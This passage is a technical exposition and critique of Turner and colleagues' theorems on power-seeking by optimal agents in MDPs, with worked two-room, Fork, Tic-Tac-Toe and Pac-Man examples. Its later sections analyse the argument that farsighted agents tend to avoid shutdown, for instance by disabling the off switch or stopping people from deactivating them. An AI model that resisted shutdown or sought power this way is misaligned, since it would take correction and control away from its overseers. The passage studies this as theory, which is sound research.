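| Off | 1/5 + 17/480 | 113/480, about 0.24 | 0.500 |
| Left | 1/5 for staying in L1, 3/32 for alternating | 47/160, about 0.29 | 0.583 |
| Right | 113/480 each for R1 and R2 | 113/240, about 0.47 | 0.667 |

The moves rank in the same order on both measures, but the gaps differ. Going right is twice as likely to be optimal as going to Off, although it leads to only a third more POWER.

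Going right is also optimal for slightly less than half of all reward functions, so a random farsighted agent is slightly more likely to make some other first move, even though no other single move is as likely. Turner and colleagues give a similar warning, using an environment where the most likely action has an optimality probability of only 2/5. Their claims about what optimal policies tend to do are comparisons between actions, and don't imply that most agents will take the more likely one.

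### The charge of tautology

Someone might object that the agreement in order is guaranteed. If power is the ability to achieve goals, it seems true by definition that agents who are good at achieving goals will seek it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith as saying that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

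Turner and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which the action leading to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. Their argument can be reconstructed with five states, including two final ones, Y and Z:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Fork | N or E |
| N | N or E |
| E | Y or Z |
| Y | Y only |
| Z | Z only |

This example assumes a very farsighted agent and uniform IID rewards. From N, the agent can end up in N, Y or Z, so N has POWER 3/4, the mean of the best of three draws. From E, it can end up only in Y or Z, so E has POWER 2/3. Going to N is therefore more POWER-seeking than going to E.

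If N has a higher reward than Y and Z, an agent at Fork goes to N and stays there. This happens for one third of reward functions. If Y or Z has the highest reward, the agent gets there through E, because going through N would be a detour. Going to N is therefore optimal with probability 1/3, and going to E with probability 2/3.

The detour is never strictly best, for the same reason that alternating between R1 and R2 never is. Spending one step in N and then going to E has a value between those of staying in N and going straight to E. N's connection to E helps an agent that is already in N and wants to be in Y, but an agent at Fork that wants to be in Y has no reason to enter N.

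With uniform IID rewards, the POWER of N is 2/3 + γ²/12, the POWER of E is 2/3 for every γ, and the optimality probability of going to N is 1/2 − γ/6. So at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, not just those close to 1, N has more POWER than E but is less likely to be optimal.

In his dissertation, Turner uses the same graph to prove a second proposition, that an action can lead to more POWER under most reward distributions without being more likely to be optimal under most of them. The definition of "most" here involves swapping rewards between states.

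An action that seeks more POWER can be less likely to be optimal even without a detour. Turner and colleagues prove that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, staying in place always seeks at least as much POWER as any other action, wherever staying is possible. The agent can still go later to anything it could go to now, and the delay makes no difference in the limit. Suppose the agent in the two-room example could also stay at Start. Staying would then seek more POWER than any other first move. But repeating the calculation above with one more state gives staying an optimality probability of only about 0.19, against 0.38 for going right. An agent that stays at Start forever never reaches the states it has kept available. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to money, which a consumer earns in order to spend. A policy may likewise gain POWER at one state and give it up at the next to get more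 reward.

### Means and medians

POWER is a mean, while optimality probability behaves more like a median. In the Fork example at γ = 0.9, going to N is better for 35% of reward functions, by about 0.24 per step on average. Going to E is better for the other 65%, but only by about 0.04, because an agent that goes to N by mistake loses just one step before moving on.

N is better than E on average over all reward functions because its few large gains outweigh its many small losses. But E is better for more than half of the reward functions, so the median difference favors E. An optimal agent takes the better action however small the margin, so the size of the margin doesn't affect the optimality probability.

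With only two actions, the comparison with a median is exact, because the action favoured by the median difference is more often optimal. With three or more, the comparison is looser, because an action can beat each rival individually in more than half of cases and still be the best of all in fewer than half.

Turner and colleagues also describe a setting in which an agent should choose by average optimal value. The agent receives a new task from time to time, drawn from a known distribution, and has enough free time between tasks to reach any state. Because it doesn't yet know its next task, it should wait in the state with the highest average optimal value, which is also the state with the most POWER when reward is IID. Likewise, if an agent at Fork learned its reward function only after its first move, it should go to N, where it could expect a long-run reward of 3/4 per step instead of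 2/3. In the counterexample, the agent already knows its reward function when it chooses, so it gains nothing from options that are useful only for other goals. I think this difference in what the agent knows best explains why the option with more POWER is not always optimal, since it also explains why agents that are unsure of their task have a more direct reason to seek POWER.

### Gallow's remark about definitions of power

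The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, raises a related worry, which Tarsney quotes. If we define power as the ability to pursue your own ends effectively and without giving anything up, then more power is always worth having, since it can't leave you worse off. This makes the instrumental value of power easy to establish and, Gallow writes, "for that very reason" uninteresting.

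In an MDP, this kind of power corresponds exactly to the optimal value of a state under the agent's own reward function. The agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does, so an optimal policy always takes the action with the highest expected optimal value at the next step. If power meant optimal value, "optimal agents seek power" would be true for every reward function in every environment, but it would be useless for prediction because an observer would have to know the agent's goal to know which states were powerful.

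Tarsney points out that Gallow's notion of power is relative to the agent's own ends. He argues that if we want to predict what agents will do without knowing their goals, our measure of power can't depend on those goals. POWER meets this requirement, because once the environment, discount rate and reward distribution are fixed, a state has the same POWER for every agent, whatever the agent's goal. Gaining POWER can also have a drawback. In the Fork example, going to N gives the agent extra options but delays it by one step, and for two thirds of reward functions a farsighted agent does better not to go there.

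Gallow's remark therefore doesn't apply to POWER in general, but it does when the reward distribution is very narrow. If the distribution contains only one reward function, POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1 is the best long-run average reward achievable under that function. Optimal policies then always move to where POWER is highest, so the claim that they seek POWER is trivial again. With a wide range of reward functions, the agent's own goal makes up only a small part of the average, and any link between POWER and what the agent does has to be proved.

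Some of those proofs may still be quite simple. If one action leaves an agent with every option that another does, plus others, then unsurprisingly the first is better for more goals. Tarsney accepts that such results are elementary, but he doesn't think that makes them unimportant. They also imply that an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach the more powerful position, which matters to anyone predicting its behaviour.

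## Why states with more options have more POWER for most reward functions

Two actions are easy to compare if one leaves the agent with every option the other does, and more. The two rooms have no states in common, so neither action does this. An agent that goes right gives up every option on the left, and if L1 is the only state with any reward, going left is better. Which state has more POWER also depends on the reward distribution.

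To say that the right room still offers more options, we need a way to compare options that involve different states. We also need a way to count reward functions, even though there are infinitely many. Turner and colleagues do both by swapping rewards between states.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A permutation of the states maps each state to a state, with no two mapped to the same one. Applying it to a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but rearranges which states have them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can make from it. Eight states have 8! = 40,320 permutations, so an orbit in the two-room example has at most 40,320 members. It has fewer if some states have equal rewards, and only one if all of them do. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so we can count within each orbit instead of across the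 infinite set of all reward functions.

One small orbit contains the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. For any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, they compare as follows:

| Rewarded state | Best first move from Start | More POWER: L1 or R1? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All equally good | Equal |
| Off | Off | Equal |
| L0 | Left | Equal |
| L1 | Left | L1 |
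| L2 | Left | L1 |
| R0 | Right | Equal |
| R1 | Right | R1 |
| R2 | Right | R1 |

Three of these reward functions favour going left, three favour going right, and one favours Off. The last, which rewards Start, favours no move, because the agent collects that reward before it moves and can't come back. L1 and R1 also tie in POWER, at two each.

Turner and colleagues define "most" so that such ties are allowed. Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the reward distribution, such as the POWER of two states or the optimality probabilities of two actions. Then f ≥ g holds for most distributions in some class if, for every distribution D in that class,

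(number of members of D's orbit with f > g) ≥ (number of members of D's orbit with f < g)

They compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit votes for whichever of f and g is larger for that member. The favoured side may tie in an orbit, but it must not lose in any. Members for which f and g are equal don't vote, so the winner needn't have a majority of the whole orbit.

The reward functions that give 1 to two states and 0 to the other six show how this can turn out. There are 28 of them. For an agent at Start with γ = 0.9, the comparison of left and right comes out like this:

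- Going right is better for 10. In three of these, both rewards are in the right room, and in three more, one is in the right room and the other at Start. The other four pair L0 or L2 with R1 or R2.
- Going left is better for 8. Six of these mirror the first six cases above, and two pair R0 with L1 or L2.
- The remaining 10 favour neither. Seven include Off, which is then the best place to go, and in the other three the two rooms are equally good.

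So going right is strictly better than going left for 10 of the 28 reward functions in the orbit (36%) and strictly worse for 8. The other 10 are ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up that proves larger shares for some environments, describes the original results as covering "at least half" of every orbit. This is correct only if ties count in favour, which here gives going right 20 of the 28.

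A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, whose members are obtained by applying the same permutation to every reward function in the distribution. In the earlier example, L0 always has reward 1 and the other seven rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The orbit of that distribution has eight members, one for each state that could have the guaranteed reward. At every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, L1 has more POWER than R1 in the two cases where the guaranteed reward is at L1 or L2, and R1 has more POWER in the other six. Those six include the four cases where the guaranteed reward is at Start, Off, L0 or R0 and does not affect either state's POWER.

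When every state draws its reward from the same distribution independently (the IID case), permuting the states changes nothing, so the orbit has one member. A claim that holds for most members of every orbit therefore holds for every IID distribution in the class. If a distribution instead puts all its probability on one reward function, its orbit is just the orbit of that function, so the theorems don't require uncertainty about the agent's goal. They do count every member of an orbit equally, which may or may not be fair.

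### When one set of options contains a copy of another

From L1, the agent can stay there or alternate between L1 and L2. If we swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, and leave the other four states in place, these options become staying in R1 and alternating between R1 and R2. The agent can do either from R1. It can also move to R2 and stay there, which has no counterpart from L1. R1 therefore offers more than L1 in a precise sense, even though they lead to different states.

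A set of visit distributions contains a copy of another set if some permutation φ of the states maps every member of the second set into the first. The permutation must be an involution, which means it only swaps pairs of states and leaves any others in place. The same φ must work at every discount rate, so the copied options must match in timing as well as in shape, and a route that reaches its destination one step later is not a copy.

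Proposition 6.6 in the paper by Turner and colleagues uses this condition to compare states:

If the options of state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options of state s′, then at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1, POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most bounded reward distributions.

The dominated options of s′ need no copies because they never raise the best value an agent can get. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the result in terms of an observer's credences about the reward. Whatever those credences are, at least as many permutations of the states make s more powerful than s′ as make s′ more powerful than s. The comparison comes out the same whether we count permutations or distinct members of the orbit, because each member comes from the same number of permutations.

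In the two-room example, the proposition ranks L1 and R1 above Off, and R1 above L1. It doesn't compare Start with Off, because the only option from Off is to stay there, and a copy of that option from Start would require the agent to stay at Start, which it can't do. Yet Start has at least as much POWER as Off under every distribution, because the agent can go from Start to Off on its first move and POWER ignores the reward of the state it starts in. The proposition's condition is therefore sufficient for having at least as much POWER, but not necessary. A more general lemma in the paper's appendix leaves out the initial visit and covers the comparison between Start and Off.

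### The proof

The proof has three steps, all at a fixed discount rate. Let POWER(s | D) be the POWER of s under the reward distribution D. Let φ be the swap that copies the options of s′ into those of s, and let φD be D after the same swap of rewards.

The first step is to notice that if the states on a route and the rewards move together, the route earns as much as before. In the notation for visit distributions, (φ**f**) · (φ**r**) = **f** · **r**. Each copied option is therefore worth as much under the permuted rewards as the original was under the old ones. An agent at s has all the copied options and possibly others, so it can do at least as well under φ**r** as an agent at s′ could under **r**. The reward of the starting state doesn't disturb this comparison, because every option begins with a visit to its own starting state and so φ must take s′ to s. Averaging over reward functions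 gives

POWER(s′ | D) ≤ POWER(s | φD)

for every bounded distribution D.

Now suppose that D goes against the proposition, so that s′ has more POWER than s. Then

POWER(s′ | φD) ≤ POWER(s | φφD) = POWER(s | D) < POWER(s′ | D) ≤ POWER(s | φD)

The first inequality is the previous result applied to φD. The equality holds because φ is its own inverse, so applying it twice restores D. The strict inequality is the assumption about D, and the last inequality is the previous result applied to D. Together, these steps show that s has more POWER than s′ under φD.

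For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and L1, L2, R1 and R2 have rewards 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. L1 has POWER (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2)/1.9, or about 0.516, and R1 has 0.4, so L1 has the higher POWER under this reward function. After the swap, the rewards are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 in the same order, so L1 has about 0.353 and R1 has 0.8. With these numbers, the chain is 0.353 ≤ 0.4 = 0.4 < 0.516 ≤ 0.8.

The swap takes each member of the orbit that favours s′ to a member that favours s. Swapping twice returns the original member, so the swap never takes two different members to the same one. At least as many members therefore favour s as favour s′. This holds in every orbit, as the definition of "most" requires.

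The swap has to be its own inverse for the equality in the middle of the chain. Otherwise φφD is some third distribution, about which the assumption gives no information. This isn't just a convenience for the proof, because the proposition is false without it. A small environment with five states shows this:

| State | Where chance takes the agent |
|---|---|
| U | T3 with probability 2/3, T2 with probability 1/3 |
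| V | T1 with probability 2/3, T3 with probability 1/3 |
| T1, T2, T3 | Stays there |

The agent has no choices here, so each state has one option. The permutation that swaps U and V and sends T1 to T2, T2 to T3 and T3 to T1 turns U's option into V's, but it cycles the last three states instead of swapping states in pairs. If Proposition 6.6 allowed any permutation, it would imply that V has at least as much POWER as U for most reward functions.

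Suppose only one state has a reward. A reward at T1 favours V, rewards at T2 and T3 favour U, and rewards at the other two states make no difference. More of these rewards therefore favour U than V, by 2 to 1. The chain does not hold for the reward at T2. Moving the states around once puts that reward at T3, where it still favours U, and moving them the same way again puts it at T1 instead of back at T2.

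### From states to actions

Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to two actions available in one state. Let a and a′ be actions at s, and suppose the options that begin with a contain a copy of the options that begin with a′. Turner and colleagues then prove two things for every discount rate from 0 to 1:

- Action a leads to at least as much POWER on average as a′, for most bounded reward distributions, provided that the agent can't return to s after taking a′.
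- Action a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most reward distributions of any kind, provided that the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s (or an action with the same effect).

The states beyond an action are all the states the agent might visit at any time after taking it, not just on the next step.

In the two-room example, let s be Start, a be going right and a′ be going left. Going left offers four visit distributions: the agent can go to L1 and stay, go to L1 and alternate, go to L2 and alternate, or pass through L2 and settle in L1. Swapping L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns these into four of the six distributions that begin by going right.

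Both reachability conditions are also met. The agent can't return to Start from the left room, so the first result applies. The second applies because the agent can enter the rooms only by going left or right at Start, and Off leads nowhere else. For most distributions, going right is therefore at least as POWER-seeking as going left and at least as likely to be optimal.

The condition for POWER is needed because the copied options include only policies that take a′ every time the agent is at s. If both rooms had a way back to Start, an agent in the left room could return and then go right. Its POWER would then include the right room's options, which are missing from the list of options that begin by going left. The condition restricts only a′, because a way back from the right room alone could only add to the POWER an agent has after going right.

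The condition for optimality is needed because an optimal action has to beat every other action, not just one. When the proof swaps the rewards of the two rooms, the values of all the other actions must stay the same. Going to Off meets this condition because the swap doesn't change the reward at Off. The proof then uses the same chain of inequalities as before, with optimality probabilities in place of POWER.

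If Start has a fourth exit that leads straight to R2, the options that begin by going right still contain a copy of those that begin by going left, and the agent still can't return to Start. Going right is therefore still at least as POWER-seeking as going left for most distributions. But the agent can now reach the right room without going right, which violates the condition for optimality, so the conclusion about optimality no longer holds.

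Of the eight reward functions that each reward a single state, the three that reward L0, L1 or L2 still make going left optimal. The two that reward R0 or R1 make going right optimal, though for R1 the side door is equally good. For a reward at R2, the side door is strictly better than going right because it gets the agent there a step sooner. Among these six reward functions, going left is now optimal for three and going right for only two. The swap maps the reward at L2, which makes going left optimal, to the reward at R2, which no longer makes going right optimal.

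*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* sums up the next step as "Because states with more options have more power, they tend to be optimal." The side door example shows why this doesn't follow from POWER alone. The results about POWER and optimality share a premise about options, but they need different conditions on the environment.

The Fork environment, where going to N is a detour for most reward functions, shows the difference between POWER and optimality even more clearly. Every route through N to the final states Y and Z takes an extra step, so neither the set of options that begins with going to N nor the set that begins with going to E contains a copy of the other. Proposition 6.9 therefore doesn't apply. Of the five reward functions that reward a single state, as γ approaches 1, the one that rewards N gives N more POWER than E, and the other four give them equal POWER. But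 going to E is the better move for three of the five, those that reward E, Y or Z, while going to N is better only for the one that rewards N.

Exact copies are rare outside simple examples. If the agent had to take one extra step along a corridor before entering the right room, the options on the left would no longer have copies on the right, and Proposition 6.9 would not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these symmetries are hard to satisfy, and their results about long-run average reward require weaker conditions.

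They also give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase, and say the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since this would leave strictly fewer options. This is reasonable as an informal argument, but taken literally, the proposition would rarely apply to such a robot. The robot normally has several ways of not breaking the vase, and each can lead to many of the same later states, so the proposition's condition for optimality isn't met.

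### When the tendency is strict

The results so far allow the two sides to be tied in every orbit. If R1 had exactly the same options as L1 under other names, Proposition 6.6 would hold in both directions. The tendency is strict, and holds in only one direction, if s has a non-dominated option that is not a copy of any non-dominated option of s′. R1 has such an option, since it can move to R2 and stay there.

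The proof uses an IID distribution with continuous, bounded rewards. The extra option is strictly the best for a set of reward functions with positive probability, so it raises the average. An IID distribution is the only member of its orbit, so s has more POWER for every distribution in that orbit. The argument works for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. It can fail at 0, where L1 and R1 have equal POWER under any IID distribution.

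An extra option doesn't make the tendency strict if that option is dominated. Suppose an agent at state M can stay there or move to a terminal state T. At R1, it has copies of both options and can also alternate between R1 and R2. Alternating is never uniquely best, so it adds no value for an agent that starts at R1 and knows its goal, and M and R1 tie in every orbit.

For actions, the extra option must begin with a, match no option that begins with a′, and be non-dominated among all the agent's options from s. Going right from Start offers two options without a counterpart on the left. One is to go to R1 first and then move to R2 for good, which is dominated and doesn't count. The other is to go directly to R2 and stay, which is non-dominated and enough to meet the condition.

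A strict tendency guarantees only that more reward functions favour one side than the other in at least one orbit, and that the reverse is not true in any orbit. For example, going right satisfies the condition for strictness, yet the eight single-state reward functions split evenly between left and right. The condition also doesn't determine how large the margin is.

### Why the pairwise results don't give a joint ranking

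Proposition 6.6 shows that each of three comparisons holds for most distributions: Off has no more POWER than L1, L1 has no more than R1, and Off has no more than R1. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that this doesn't imply that most distributions rank the three states in the order Off, L1, R1, because the members of an orbit that satisfy one comparison may not satisfy another.

The gap can be large. Suppose each state's reward is an independent uniform draw, and compare the POWER of the three states separately under each resulting reward function, with γ approaching 1. The definitions give these shares:

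| Comparison | Share of reward functions |
|---|---|
| Off below L1 | 7/12, about 58% |
| L1 below R1 | 29/48, about 60% |
| Off below R1 | 2/3, about 67% |
| Off below L1 and L1 below R1 | 139/480, about 29% |

Drawing the rewards this way is equivalent to drawing an orbit and then picking one of its members at random, so these shares are also averages over orbits. The average for the full ranking is about 29%, so in some orbits the ranking holds for fewer than a third of the members, even though each pairwise comparison holds for most reward functions in the sense defined above.

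The two comparisons also use different swaps. The first exchanges Off with L1, and the second exchanges L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Applying the first swap and then the second sends Off to R1, R1 to L1 and L1 to Off. This three-state cycle isn't its own inverse, so the proof can't use the combined swaps. Comparing Off with R1 requires a new swap that exchanges only those two states.

The full ranking does hold when POWER is averaged over a single IID distribution with continuous, bounded rewards, at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The orbit of such a distribution has only one member, so all three comparisons must be true of the same distribution.

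## Average reward, terminal states and the avoidance of shutdown

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at every discount rate, but this requires conditions so strict that the propositions rarely apply. One extra step in a corridor is enough to stop one set of options from containing a copy of another. That step doesn't matter to an agent that maximizes its average reward per step in the long run, because the agent passes through the corridor once and the reward it collects there doesn't change an average over infinite time. By this standard, two sets of options match if the places where the agent can keep spending its time match, however long it takes to reach them.

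An early version of the paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), used this idea in a simpler setting, with IID rewards and a deterministic environment. It considered an agent whose worthwhile routes all end in states where it stays for good. As γ approaches 1, each of these final states is equally likely to be the best. The probability that it is optimal to end up in a given group of them is therefore the group's share of all the final states.

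Turner's informal account of the IID results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, applies this to Tic-Tac-Toe against an opponent with fixed replies. In the position shown, five moves end the game at once and a sixth can lead to five other final positions. For a farsighted agent with random rewards, the sixth move is optimal with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10. These probabilities don't depend on which positions are wins, because a random reward function is as likely to favour a lost position as a won one.

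The published version of the paper covers stochastic environments and every reward distribution, but it no longer gives exact shares, and its comparisons hold only for most reward functions.

### Recurrent state distributions

A recurrent state distribution (RSD) lists the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. To get it from a visit distribution **f**, multiply by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1:

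RSD(s) = the set of limits of (1 − γ)**f**(γ) as γ → 1, one for each policy's visit distribution **f** from s

The entries of an RSD add up to 1. If chance decides which of two terminal states a policy ends up in, the entries are the probabilities of the two outcomes. From Start in the two-room example, the eleven visit distributions reduce to six RSDs:

| Long-run behaviour | Share of time | Visit distributions that lead to it |
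|---|---|---|
| Stay in Off | Off 1 | 1 |
| Stay in L1 | L1 1 | 2 |
| Alternate between L1 and L2 | L1 ½, L2 ½ | 2 |
| Stay in R1 | R1 1 | 2 |
| Alternate between R1 and R2 | R1 ½, R2 ½ | 2 |
| Stay in R2 | R2 1 | 2 |

Alternating between R1 and R2 is still dominated, but each of the other five RSDs is strictly best under some reward function. None of the six RSDs includes Start, L0 or R0, so the rewards of those states don't affect any average.

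The average reward of a policy with RSD **d** is **d** · **r**. Turner and colleagues call a policy average-optimal if its RSD from every state has the highest average reward available from that state. For a set D of RSDs from s, P(D, average) is the probability over the reward distribution that some average-optimal policy has its RSD from s in D.

They also prove that RSDs alone determine POWER at γ = 1:

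POWER(s, 1) = E[the largest **d** · **r** over all **d** in RSD(s)]

With this identity, the swapping argument behind Proposition 6.6 also proves Proposition 6.12:

If RSD(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated members of RSD(s′), then POWER(s, 1) ≥ POWER(s′, 1) for most bounded reward distributions.

The tendency is strict if s has a non-dominated RSD that is not a copy of any non-dominated RSD of s′.

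Proposition 6.12 applies to comparisons that Proposition 6.6 doesn't cover. For example, it applies to Start and Off, because staying in Off is one of the RSDs from Start. It also applies when a corridor leads to the right room, because a corridor of any length doesn't change the RSDs beyond it. At γ = 1, the state at the corridor's entrance therefore has more POWER than L0 for most distributions.

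Such matches are common in environments with a regular layout. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move freely among three similar rooms. A room number and a place within the room specify the agent's position, so swapping two room numbers turns the RSDs of one room into those of another.

### Comparing sets of long-run behaviours

Theorem 6.13 compares where average-optimal policies end up. Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs from the same state s. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no state visited in D or D′ also appears in any of the remaining non-dominated RSDs from s. Then

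P(D, average) ≥ P(D′, average) for most reward distributions.

The tendency is strict if D includes a non-dominated RSD that is not one of the copies.

The requirement about shared states ensures that swapping rewards between D and D′ leaves the average rewards of the other options unchanged. Without it, the conclusion can be false. Staying in Off and staying in L1 are copies of each other, since each puts all its weight on one state. If the theorem applied to them, it would imply that they are equally likely to be optimal under IID rewards. But with uniform IID rewards, the earlier calculation gave staying in Off a probability of 113/480, or about 0.24, and staying in L1 only 0.20. The probability for L1 is lower because alternating between L1 and L2 also benefits from a high reward at L1 and is sometimes optimal instead, whereas no other option includes Off.

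The two rooms meet the requirement. Let D contain the three RSDs in the right room and D′ the two in the left. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns the members of D′ into members of D. The only other RSD from Start is staying in Off, which shares no state with either room. Staying in R2 is non-dominated, and the swap does not produce it from any member of D′, so the tendency to go right is strict.

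We can now count the orbit of 28 reward functions, those that give 1 to two states and 0 to the rest, by average reward instead. Turner and colleagues do not carry out this count, but it follows from their definitions. The best average reward in the right room is the larger of the rewards of R1 and R2. In the left room it is either the reward of L1 or the mean of the rewards of L1 and L2, whichever is larger. In Off it is the reward of Off. Comparing these three numbers gives:

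| Average-optimal first move | Positions of the two rewards | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and not left | R1 or R2 with one of Start, Off, L0, L2 and R0 (10); R1 with R2 (1) | 11 |
| Left, and not right | L1 with one of Start, Off, L0, L2 and R0 (5); L2 with one of Start, L0 and R0 (3) | 8 |
| Left and right both | L1 with R1 or R2 (2); any two of Start, L0 and R0 (3) | 5 |
| Off alone | Off with one of Start, L0, L2 and R0 | 4 |

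So 11 members of the orbit favour right over left, 8 favour left over right, and 9 favour neither. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms turns each of the 8 into a different one of the 11. The other three that favour right assign reward to R2 and Off, R1 and L2, or R2 and L2. In each of them the agent can earn 1 at every step in the right room but at most ½ on average in the left, where it can't stay in L2.

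At γ = 0.9 and every discount rate closer to 1, the same orbit divides 10 to 8, with 10 favouring neither. The difference comes from rewards that affect the total but not the average. If Off and R1 are the rewarded states, a discounting agent should go to Off, because Off is one step closer than R1. Both give the same average reward, so going right is also average-optimal. *From single choice to successive choices*, a forum post about extending these results, warns that average reward "never cares about transient rewards". An average-optimal policy can therefore be suboptimal at every discount rate below 1.

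### From a terminal state to the avoidance of shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies Theorem 6.13 to a single state x where the agent can stay for good. Write **e**ₓ for the RSD that puts all its weight on x. If the agent can reach x from s with certainty, and can also reach with certainty at least one other state where it can stay, then

P(all RSDs from s except **e**ₓ, average) ≥ P(**e**ₓ alone, average) for most reward distributions.

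The tendency is strict if there is a third state where the agent can stay. The requirement about shared states is met automatically here, because the two sets being compared together contain every RSD from s.

Turner and colleagues use the corollary to argue that optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off. In the two-room example, their argument runs as follows:

1. Off represents shutdown and is a terminal state, so staying there forever is one of the RSDs from Start.
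2. The agent can also stay in L1, R1 or R2. By the corollary, for most reward distributions it is at least as likely to be average-optimal to end up somewhere other than Off as to end up in Off.
3. An agent that enters Off never leaves it. A policy that ends up anywhere else must therefore avoid Off completely.

For 18 of the 28 reward functions in the orbit, every average-optimal policy avoids Off. For 4 of them, every average-optimal policy goes to Off, and for the other 6, going to Off and avoiding it are both average-optimal.

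The corollary guarantees only that at least as many members of an orbit favor avoiding Off as favor going there. A counting argument gives a stronger bound when there are many other states where the agent can stay. Suppose there are n of them. Across any orbit, each of the n + 1 states, including Off, has the highest reward in the group equally often. Going to Off can therefore be the only average-optimal choice for at most one in n + 1 members of the orbit, which is a quarter with three other states and one in a thousand with 999.

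Step 3 distinguishes shutdown from other states. The corollary applies to any single state where the agent can stay, so an average-optimal robot also tends not to stay forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room. It may still cross that spot or pause there on its way elsewhere. The argument depends on shutdown being permanent. If people always restarted the agent from Off, then Off would be like that spot, and the corollary would give no reason to avoid it.

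The corollary implies only that any given state that leads only to itself is unlikely to be the right choice when there are many others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* is too general when it describes the underlying point as a tendency to avoid such states because they close off options. In Tic-Tac-Toe, every line of play ends in such a state, and an optimal agent has to choose one.

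The early version of the paper extends the argument to an agent that will be shut down unless it acts to prevent it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small navigation problem from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which the agent can settle in any of eleven states. If one of these represents shutdown, some other state has the highest reward for 10 in 11 IID reward functions. In those cases, a sufficiently farsighted agent does best by preventing shutdown, however complicated that is.

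This conclusion depends on taking the limit as γ approaches 1, because at any fixed γ below 1 a delay reduces the value of the rewards that follow. Suppose preventing shutdown takes 100 steps without reward, after which the agent collects b at every step, while accepting shutdown would give it a at every step from the start. At γ = 0.99, the delay multiplies the value of b by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so preventing shutdown is better only if b is at least 2.7 times a. If an agent has a fixed discount rate and shutdown is hard enough to prevent, allowing shutdown is optimal for many reward functions.

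*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) adapts the shutdown argument to goals that fit an agent's training, again for discount rates close enough to 1.

### Pac-Man

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules of movement and death but remove its score, which leaves a rewardless MDP. They consider a moment when going left would run the agent into a ghost and end in a terminal "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible RSDs.

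Going left leaves only one of these RSDs available, so Corollary 6.14 applies. For most reward functions, including the many that don't resemble the usual score, average-optimal policies don't go left. A reward function that makes immediate death optimal must give the "game over" state a higher reward than the best average reward the agent could get elsewhere.

Turner notes that the simpler theorem about separate sets of final states doesn't cover this case. A player who survives now can still die later, so if every death leads to the same screen, the player can reach that screen by going either way. The corollary avoids the problem by comparing one RSD with all the others, instead of comparing everything reachable by going left with everything reachable by going right.

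How strongly optimal policies avoid death depends on what the "game over" screen shows. If every death leads to the same generic screen, most reward functions make it optimal never to die. In the paper's version, the screen shows the final configuration of the game, so different deaths lead to different terminal states. Many of the thousands of alternatives to dying immediately may then be later deaths, and an optimal agent may stay alive mainly to choose among ways of dying. Turner and colleagues therefore claim only that optimal policies tend to avoid immediate death.

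Anyone who counts terminal states has to say what makes two of them different. *MDPs are not subjective* argues that the modeller can't choose how many there are, because the task and the way the agent encodes its observations and actions determine the states and transitions. Turner is responding to the objection that a single "game over" screen could just as well be modelled as an enormous number of states that look alike. He accepts that if there really were so many, an agent following an optimal policy would tend to die immediately, because dying would then offer the most choice. But if the encoding produces the same observation after every death, there is only one such state, and no reward function over those observations can distinguish the deaths.

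This answer is good for an existing game-playing program, whose encoding anyone with access can inspect. It helps less with a hypothetical future agent whose encoding nobody knows yet. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed the objection by enlarging the shutdown state.

### Final states and the routes to them

Theorem 6.13 concerns where average-optimal agents end up, but Turner and colleagues warn that it does not determine how they get there. In the Fork environment, going to N first is average-optimal for every reward function, because an agent that detours through N can still reach the final states Y and Z without lowering its average reward. Going to E first is average-optimal with probability only 2/3 when rewards are uniform and IID. Yet for discounting agents with γ near 1, E was the more likely first move, so the two criteria rank the moves in opposite orders.

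The theorem does apply to actions at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, such as the choice between left and right at Start. If two actions lead to disjoint sets of RSDs, the first set contains a copy of the second, and the requirement about shared states holds, then the first action tends to be average-optimal over the second. By Proposition 6.12, it also tends to be POWER-seeking. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Because POWER is continuous in γ, a strict POWER advantage at γ = 1 also holds at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave to future work how average optimality relates to optimality at those discount rates.

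An agent can avoid the Off state by disabling the switch, or by behaving so well that nobody wants to use it. If both routes lead to the same recurrent state distributions (RSDs), an agent maximizing average reward has no reason to prefer either. Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. This follows from the theorem only if we also assume that resisting people opens up better long-run behaviours than satisfying them does, or that people would deactivate the agent however it behaved.

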